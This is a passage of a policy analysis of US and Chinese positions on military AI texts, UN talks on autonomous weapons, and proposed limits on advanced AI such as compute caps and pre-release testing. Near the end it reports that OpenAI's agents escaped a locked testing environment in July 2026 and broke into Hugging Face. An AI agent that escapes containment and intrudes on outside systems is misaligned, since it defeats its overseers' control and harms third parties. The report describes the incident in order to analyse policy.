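| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Voted against | Apparently abstained |
| REAIM, February 2026 | Nothing about nuclear weapons | Stayed out | Stayed out |

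The entry for China's 2025 vote relies on two sources. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and China is not among the nine opponents. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained.

Xi agreed to the principle of human control with Biden two months after Seoul, so China cannot have objected to the principle itself. But the Seoul wording was much broader, because it also covered systems that inform a decision to launch without making it, such as software that scans radar data for incoming missiles. A state that let AI run its early warning unsupervised would depart from the Seoul text but could still keep the promise that Xi and Biden made. China has been building an early-warning system for its nuclear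 forces, so the difference may have mattered to it.

The origin of the wording may also have mattered. The Seoul paragraph closely followed a formula that the United States, Britain and France had published in 2022. China might have been reluctant to adopt a Western formula at a summit hosted by an American ally, but willing to agree on a shorter statement with the American president as an equal.

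The 2026 text dropped the nuclear paragraph, but China still did not join. Under the pretext test (whether a state joins once the clause is removed), this is evidence that the paragraph was not the main obstacle. The test is imperfect here because the 2026 text was also more concrete, and China could have had different reasons for declining in 2024 and 2026. I think the nuclear paragraph explains at most part of China's refusal.

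American policy on the same principle has been less steady than China's. The United States put a similar clause in the first version of its Political Declaration, removed it in November 2023, endorsed the principle at Seoul and then voted against the UN resolution in 2025. The change from Biden to Trump explains some of this, but not why Britain and France also opposed the resolution despite promising human control in 2022.

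The resolution "demanded" what the three Western powers had promised voluntarily, and it presented human control as a stopgap until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. If so, they object to outside supervision of a rule they say they already follow.

### Why neither power endorsed the 2026 text

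Neither the United States nor China seems to have published a specific reason for declining to join the declaration at A Coruña, though China came closest. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account of what China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit. He called for weapons to remain under human control at all times, respect for humanitarian law, and the United Nations to play "its due role". He also said China would not enter an AI arms race.

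Most of that would fit in the text China declined. Only the preference for the United Nations suggests a reason for declining, and it is a weak one because China had endorsed the 2023 text from the same series of summits. RSIS also points out that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, so the summits and the UN were not competing.

Everything else is inference, some of it from people who were in the room:

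| Proposed reason | Who proposed it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels between the United States and Europe made governments wary of joint texts | Delegates who spoke to Reuters | Fits the American refusal better than the Chinese one |
| Governments disliked the more concrete policies | Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process | Fits both, though the text kept an exception for national security |
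| The United States wanted to protect its lead | Jin Liang of Beijing Daily | The text did not limit what anyone could build |
| China found the principles vague and biased towards early leaders | Jin Liang | China had endorsed a vaguer text in 2023 |
| Nobody could check compliance | Jin Liang | Equally true in 2023, when both powers endorsed |

Jin's account, which Geopolitechs summarises, is a Chinese newspaper writer's analysis and not a statement of Chinese policy. He describes the United States as refusing "binding international rules", but the text was not binding. He also complains that the text was vague, which conflicts with Afina's observation that governments balked because it had become more specific. Both explanations could be true of different governments, but Afina's fits China's record better, because China left the series as the texts became more detailed.

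The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and the fear of limiting themselves while adversaries do not. The comparison fits real restrictions on military AI but hardly applies to *Pathways to Action*. A government that endorsed the text and saw its rivals ignore it could have reversed any concession the same day. Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons and worry about better-armed rivals, endorsed it.

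The simplest explanation for the United States' refusal is political. The Trump administration disliked multilateral AI texts in general and was on bad terms with many of the Europeans who supported this one. China's refusal is harder to explain. It had already declined to join at Seoul, when the United States did join, so it was not simply following the Americans.

### What the United States and Russia removed in September 2026

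An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person activates it. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states make decisions by consensus.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The elements had no legal status but could form the basis of a treaty. Near the end of the talks, the United States and Russia insisted on cuts to provisions that most other governments supported, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats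 spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the last day.

| What they removed | What it might have restricted |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | What engineers may build |
| Predictability and reliability | Which systems armed forces may put into service |
| Explainability and traceability | Targeting software whose decisions nobody can reconstruct |
| Human review of targets selected by AI | How fast forces can attack |
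| Ethical considerations, and law beyond humanitarian law | The standards for judging an attack |

Without design and development, the text could grow into a rule on use but not a limit on capabilities. Removing traceability also made a rule on use harder to enforce, because investigators would struggle to establish why a weapon had, for example, struck a school.

The United States and Russia then accepted the remaining text. According to IANS, the final document still requires human control and judgement where international law does, and restricts systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict. Both governments already say they obey that law.

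The Washington Post based its account of the closed talks on three people who knew about them and on documents it reviewed. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not comment. Human Rights Watch, which gave the other account, campaigns for a treaty, but the two accounts agree on most of the deletions. In June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had not published the new version by late September. American diplomats would have had little wish to accept an international standard while their own military was revising its rules.

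### The November review conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted the rules to be legally binding.

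IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that the United States proposed non-binding guidelines and wanted five years to draft them. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, before any debate on substance, by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported it, but members had to continue informally. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that on Thursday the Russian delegation was still asking for changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

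The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Members gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The group will develop measures on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and then recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW, Anews reported.

Members argued for hours over a few words. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Reports in English give the replacement as either "elaborate" or "develop". Supporters of a treaty can claim this wording means that drafting has begun, while opponents can maintain that they have not agreed to a treaty.

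The result looks less empty when compared with that of the previous review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported that members agreed in December 2021 only to spend ten days in 2022 considering proposals and elaborating "possible measures". In 2026 they agreed to spend two years working on an instrument, with a deadline. Two years is much closer to the one year that the Red Cross and campaigners wanted than to the five that the United States wanted. However, the United States and Russia conceded nothing on legal status, and the consensus rule allows either to refuse again in 2028.

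### Who blocked a binding mandate

Press accounts consistently describe Russia as the most obstructive delegation but differ on how much the others mattered. *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, says that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome and also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of the binding rules that about 100 countries supported. Texas Public Radio reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States.

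According to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats accused the Russians of acting in bad faith and said the Americans looked for consensus. The American delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it was reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

Accounts of the European position conflict. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that argued against a binding law. IBTimes UK puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The French proposal may explain this, since reporters could describe a partly binding package as either support for binding rules or opposition to them.

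Under a consensus rule, asking who blocked a text can be misleading, because one objection is enough and further objections don't change the outcome. Even if Russia had given way, the American delegation would still have arrived with a plan for voluntary guidelines. It might have yielded once it was nearly alone, as a government seeking consensus might, but its votes in New York suggest it would not have.

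### The votes in New York

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly. It decides by majority vote, so a single state cannot block a resolution by voting no. A state's vote there is therefore better evidence of what it wants than its silence or manoeuvres at the weapons talks in Geneva.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | Major powers against |
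|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | United States, Russia |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | – | United States, Russia |

The first row comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and the second from its *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The 2025 count comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents in October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

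The United States voted against negotiations in October, although its vote could not block them, and argued against a binding mandate in November, when its opposition was enough to block one. Because it took the same position both times, it is unlikely that the United States was merely letting Russia do the blocking or that Russia was the only obstacle.

China did not vote against any of the four resolutions. It abstained in 2023.

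The American shift between 2024 and 2025 coincides with Trump's return to office, but the resolutions changed as well. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations instead of treaty talks because a few states, "notably the United States", strongly opposed such talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Biden's government thus got the negotiating mandate removed and then let the rest pass. The 2025 resolution included language on completing the experts' work with a view to future negotiations, and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations directly. A second Biden administration might have voted against the later resolutions too.

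The 163 votes in October show that a majority could start talks elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the conference that a majority of the CCW's members can convene a negotiating conference without consensus, and that the General Assembly could begin negotiations. Governments could also set up an independent process, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty made that way, but probably neither would join it.

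### Cost or change of government

The record contains no case of a major power joining a text that restricted what it could build. This is what we would expect if major powers accept only texts that don't reduce their capabilities. It also fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states mostly choose agreements that require little of them.

All eight declarations required equally little of the states that joined, so their light requirements cannot explain why the United States endorsed the Seoul text and declined the Paris one while China did the opposite. Nor can they explain why the United States voted in December 2025 against a resolution that did little more than arrange three days of informal exchanges on military AI. The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution by 167 votes to 5.

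The change of government from Biden to Trump explains fairly well which low-commitment declarations the United States joined. Biden's government joined all five that appeared during its term, but it had written one of them and negotiated another with Xi, so this record slightly overstates its willingness to join. Trump's government joined one of three, the one from Delhi, which shows that it would still sign an international text on AI when it liked the contents.

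The change of government made much less difference to the US position on binding limits. At the 2021 review conference, in Biden's first year, the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Human Rights Watch named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as chiefly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States opposed a treaty mandate again in 2024. In 2026, Trump's diplomats proposed voluntary guidelines, which were nearly the same as the 2021 offer.

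The September deletions are the best evidence that the burden of an agreement affects whether states accept it. The United States and Russia rejected a version of the text that touched on design and development, then within days accepted a less demanding version that did not. Some of what they cut, such as the reference to ethics, would have demanded little of them, so dislike of outside supervision must have played a part as well.

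Neither explanation works for China. Xi has led the country throughout, yet it joined some texts that required little of it and declined others. It endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and Delhi texts and the bilateral statement on nuclear weapons, but only one of the four multinational texts on military AI. At the Hague summit of 2023, it endorsed the vague summit declaration but stayed out of the more specific American one launched there. Either the detail or the American authorship could have deterred it, but the record is too short to tell which.

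China's position on autonomous weapons is the hardest to fit into the pattern, because Antena 3 lists it among the countries that were open to a new protocol, and a binding protocol could restrict real weapons. But there are reasons to discount this openness. In 2021 Human Rights Watch recorded China as supporting a new law only on the use of these weapons, which would leave it free to develop and build them. China has also defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that kill indiscriminately, and few armies would want those. And as long as the United States and Russia are certain to object, China can support a protocol without expecting to have to obey one. If either country dropped its objection before 2028, China would have to decide whether to accept binding limits.

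## Which limits on advanced AI the United States and China might accept

No AI text that the United States or China has joined so far limits what their developers may build. Four proposals would do so to different degrees, by capping the computing power used to train a model, limiting the use of AI to automate AI research, banning superintelligence until certain conditions hold, or requiring developers to test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before release.

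All of these limits except testing before release appear in some form in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025. The researchers expected governments to split its contents across several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. A government could therefore reject the draft as a whole and still want one part of it.

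| | Cap on training compute | Limit on automated AI research | Ban on superintelligence until conditions hold | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it forbids** | Training runs above a set size | Handing AI research over to AI systems beyond an agreed point | Building AI that outperforms people in practically every field | Releasing a model that has not passed |
| **Who loses most** | The United States, which has more chips | Whoever has the best research models, probably the United States | The country closest to superintelligence | Developers who publish their models, many of them Chinese |
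| **What others must check** | Large computing sites | What chips and staff inside AI companies are working on | Computing sites, research and any new route to superintelligence | That the released model is the one that passed |
| **Where effort would move** | Better algorithms; more computing when a model answers | Human researchers; work relabelled as ordinary software | Systems just short of the definition; other countries | Internal and military use |
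| **Clause likely to cause a dispute** | How the cap changes over time | What counts as automated research | Who decides that the conditions hold | Who runs the tests and can block a release |
| **What a government might demand in exchange** | Access to chips | An end to copying of models | An equal share in any later joint project | A promise not to use test results to shut out foreign models |

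The last row is mostly guesswork, because neither government has published demands of this kind.

### A cap on training compute

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that AI chips perform. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data, and could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

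These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone could download many of them. The draft would let people keep using those models but not retrain them heavily.

Before MIRI's version, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

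The United States would lose most from a cap because it has a larger supply of advanced chips than China, a lead its export controls are meant to preserve. Under a cap, the extra chips could still run existing models for more customers, but they could not train better ones. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers would also let members buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment from one another, with a presumption that chip sales will go through, while states outside the treaty could buy neither. By joining, China would gain access to chips that the United States now refuses to sell it, though inspectors would monitor how it used them. MIRI's researchers intend this access as an incentive to join, but an American government that tightened its chip rules in November 2026 could easily reject the treaty because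 of it.

Taiwan is another difficulty, since its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its signing as a state. MIRI's draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. Taiwan has done this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

### What three years would do to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP

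The two governments could choose a much looser cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Few companies publish how much computing power they use, so it is hard to say how many American models this cap would affect at first. Its effect would also change every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

"Effective compute" is the amount of computing that a training run's result would have required with the methods of an earlier date. It can grow even if a developer stays under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year, 9 × 10²⁶ after two and 27 × 10²⁶ after three. If they become six times as efficient each year, the figure after three years is 216 × 10²⁶.

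| | When the cap starts | After 3 years, at 3 times a year | After 3 years, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute that the cap allows | 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| FLOP needed to match a model trained at the original cap | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Time that 10,000 H100 chips need to train it | 234 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| Time that 16 H100 chips need to train it | 400 years | 15 years | 2 years |

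The times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed. The bottom row matters because MIRI's draft exempts groups of chips from monitoring if their combined power is no more than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the faster rate, someone with that much equipment could match today's capped model in about two years without being inspected.

#### How uncertain the rate is

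The figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study of language models that MIRI's researchers cite. In it, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so six times a year is slightly worse than its pessimistic end. Over three years, the cap could loosen by a factor of about 6 to 150.

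Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with cutting the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty's inspectors might get no warning of the next jump.

A cap could change how fast methods improve. Companies that could no longer train larger models would assign more researchers to finding better methods. But they would also lose the large experiments that show which methods work at scale, so it is unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down.

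#### The review clause

To stay equally restrictive, the cap would have to fall after three years to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the true factor was three a year, or to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP if it was six. If the treaty assumed three and the true factor was six, the cap would be eight times too loose by then, and the opposite mistake would make it eight times too strict.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body can lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Thirty days is quick enough, since methods that improve threefold a year get only about 9 percent better in a month. The veto is a bigger problem, because either government could refuse to renew a reduction, leaving a cap that becomes less effective as methods improve.

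The treaty could instead lower the cap automatically every year unless both governments agreed to stop. Which default each would prefer is less obvious than it looks. Suppose American developers start at 10²⁶ FLOP and Chinese developers at 10²⁵, the Chinese triple their computing every year, and both sides' methods improve threefold a year:

- With a fixed cap, Chinese developers draw level after about two years. By then both sides have models worth ten times the original limit.
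- With a cap that falls threefold a year, American models stop improving at once, and Chinese developers draw level after about one year.

If each government cared only about its relative position, the United States would therefore want a fixed cap and China a falling one. If they mainly fear the technology, both should want a falling cap, because a fixed one would soon restrain nobody. An American president might reasonably question giving up the country's advantage in chips for a limit that will be 27 times looser by early in the next president's term.

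The example assumes that both countries have equally good methods. If Chinese methods were a year behind, Chinese models would stay at about a third of the American level under either cap. The United States would therefore have more reason to join if it trusted its companies to keep their methods secret, but its officials don't trust them to. According to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that Chinese developers "distill" American models, a term he called a polite word for stealing. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers.

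A two-year treaty, renewable by agreement, might make the starting level easier to settle. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer over terms they expect to last. But with a short treaty, each side would also know when the race could resume and would have a reason to stockpile chips.

### Limiting automated AI research

The estimate of threefold annual progress covers a period when people did nearly all the research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, writes that in four years AI has gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI systems also take over the research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a compute cap would lose its effect even sooner.

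In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the signatories are asking for preparation, not for anyone to slow down now.

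A government could accept that request without restricting any developer. IFP, an American think tank, suggests a similar first step, in which the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. This would require little of either side but could produce tools that a stricter agreement would need.

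A limit on automated research would have to define the term. Engineers already use AI to write and correct code, so banning all such help would stop ordinary work at every AI company. A rule that a person must approve each experiment would be easier to accept, but an employee could approve hundreds a day without reading them. Governments might instead cap the computing power that a company uses for research by AI agents. This would partly restrict how companies use AI, but it would also slow their progress in building it.

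MIRI's draft agreement avoids the definition by restricting research by subject, whether people or AI systems carry it out. It restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. It does not restrict research on medicine, materials or other specific applications.

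MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work. To detect violations, governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. But a company that can run thousands of copies of a capable model needs fewer skilled people, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

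Checking the chips is no easier. According to MIRI's draft, detecting the creation of a new model is much simpler than detecting whether an existing one is doing forbidden work. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers could defer this problem because they judged that existing models could not yet do much to bring superintelligence closer. Amodei's description suggests that inspectors could no longer rely on that judgment.

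The United States would probably give up more under a limit on automated AI research, since its companies have more chips on which to run AI researchers. But China might count on automated research to find more efficient methods that make up for a shortage of chips. If both governments thought automated research would help them win, neither would want to limit it, and they would agree to do so only if both strongly feared where it led.

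### A ban until stated conditions hold

In 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the letter had more than 50,000 signatures.

MIRI's draft would put such a ban into law. It defines superintelligence as AI so far superior to people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one. In practice, the ban depends on a compute cap and a research limit and has the problems of both.

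The draft suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Scientists would need a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and experts would have to agree that the scientists' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build a superintelligent system. MIRI's researchers think meeting these conditions could take decades.

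The two governments would almost certainly dispute who decides when to lift the ban. If a two-member council decided by consensus, either government could keep the ban in place forever. American officials might suspect China of withholding consent until it had caught up, and Chinese officials might suspect the United States of declaring the problem solved as soon as its companies were ready. Public support would be harder to judge than scientific agreement. The Chinese government would judge its own public's consent, and its citizens, unlike Americans, could not vote it out for getting this wrong.

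Countries that refused to join would also weaken a ban more than they weakened the 1963 test ban. MIRI's draft estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. American restraint still had a point when France had the bomb, but it would have none if a third country built a superintelligence. The draft therefore relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project outside the treaty.

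In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats of that kind between the major powers. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, and they compare it to nuclear deterrence.

If they are right, a breakout is less tempting even without a treaty. But a government would still have to know what was happening inside a foreign data centre before attacking it. It would face much the same problem as an inspector, with far worse consequences if it guessed wrong. An agreed limit might help because each side would know in advance what the other would regard as a bid for dominance.

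### Testing before release

A testing rule limits capabilities only weakly, but it is the proposal closest to what governments already do. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

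Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for American law that accompanies Amodei's essay, would require developers of frontier models to test them, publish summaries of the results and report regularly on the risks. They would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Laws in California and New York already require some of this. The proposal is domestic, so an agreement with China would also have to specify which capabilities count as dangerous, which test scores block a release, and what each government tells the other.

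Both governments have a reason to want AI models tested before release that has little to do with their rivalry. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus threatens Chinese cities as much as American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise combine deterrence between states with keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries than on reducing their own, and testing before release offers a similar bargain.

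The rule would also be fairly easy to check without inspectors, because once a company releases a model, the other government can run its own tests on it. That government could not learn what the company had withheld, but a release rule does not forbid withholding. Agreeing on the tests would be harder, since a good test for cyberattacks or biological weapons contains knowledge that neither military would want to share. Each government would probably test its own developers' models and report only whether they had passed.

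Chinese companies might have more to lose from a strict test. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it after discovering a danger, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A strict test would therefore block the open release of some models that would be acceptable in closed form. China might see a test written in America as a way to drive its models out of other countries. Bessent has said he wants more open models too, so this objection could find support in Washington.

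### What the two governments say about slowing down

NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent giving one of American officials' objections to slowing down: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." This is an argument against stopping alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a verified agreement with China would answer it.

Bessent also defends the American lead for its own sake. After the Shenzhen summit, he said American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. An agreement that let China catch up would remove that defence even if nobody cheated. If he means this, the United States is closer to deadlock, and better inspections would not persuade it to join. In September, President Trump similarly said he was reluctant to add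 guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

There is also a domestic objection. Bessent told the House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, with safeguards, and that letting the large companies shape the rules would stop innovation. A compute cap would not affect small developers, who will never reach it, but they might struggle to pay for compulsory testing. A testing law that applied only to the most capable models would address most of this concern.

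Xi Jinping speaks more warmly of AI safeguards than Donald Trump does. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged them at the White House in September while Trump resisted. Xi made a similar appeal in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not ask anyone to train smaller models or do less research in either statement, so what he said is consistent with signing all four proposals or none of them.

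The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government published in October 2023, supports testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk. It opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI development. On that reasoning, China would object to a freeze that preserved the American lead, and to almost any limit that left export controls in place. No Chinese government draft of a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence appears to be public.

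Some Chinese commentators sound much like Bessent. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who says China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and is pushing ahead for that reason. Gao does not speak for the government, but his remark shows how an American effort to stay ahead for the sake of safety can itself look dangerous from China.

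Testing before release is therefore the most likely of the four, probably starting with an exchange of methods and later adding a shared list of forbidden capabilities. Preparing the tools to slow automated research could come next, because it would not bind either country. The United States would have to value restraint above its lead to accept a compute cap, and a ban would require both governments to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

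### Whether a serious accident would change the calculation

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been a prominent advocate of rapid AI progress, but he began to speak more cautiously after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

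A government might react the same way to something worse. In the payoff model, the kind of accident matters. State A, the leader, expects 3.5 points a year from mutual racing, 3 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone. Suppose it also comes to expect some yearly loss from accidents. If accidents happen only when two hurried rivals race each other, A can avoid them by cheating while the other side holds back, but if the technology itself is dangerous, A runs the same risk when it cheats.

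| Expected loss per year | Lowest discount factor if only a two-sided race is dangerous | Lowest discount factor if any racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | none below 1 | none below 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0 |

An expected loss of 1 point could mean a 1 percent yearly chance of losing 100 points in a disaster. If the expected loss were 2 points, a state that thinks any racing is dangerous would hold back even if it could cheat undetected, because it would gain nothing by winning. MIRI's researchers think political leaders would recognise this situation if they understood the risk. In a 2023 survey cited in MIRI's draft, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

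There is good reason to doubt that an accident would produce this shared belief. The Hugging Face breach did not produce it in governments. Two months later, Trump was still resisting curbs, and the two countries agreed to little more on AI than talks and an incident channel. The breach did limited damage, so it is a weak test of how they would respond to a disaster, but it shows that an event can alarm a company and have little effect on its government.

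Blame could also push the two sides apart. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Bessent's case for staying ahead would sound stronger in Washington. If an American model did similar damage in China, officials in Beijing might conclude that they needed better models to defend themselves. An accident would most help the two sides agree if officials in both capitals believed their own laboratories could easily have caused it.

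A frightened government also has easier remedies than a limit on AI. The July breach happened during a safety exercise, so the obvious response was to isolate such exercises better. After an accident with a released model, governments would probably demand stricter tests. These measures might be sensible, but they would not restrict training or research. If only one of the two governments was badly frightened, the other could hold out for larger concessions before agreeing to a limit.

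The most serious objection, made in MIRI's draft, is that governments that wait for a warning may get it too late, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous capabilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another, and by then the chips will have spread further.

If a warning does come in time, the alarm may fade before governments can design an agreement from scratch. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in ten days, but they already had a draft to work from.
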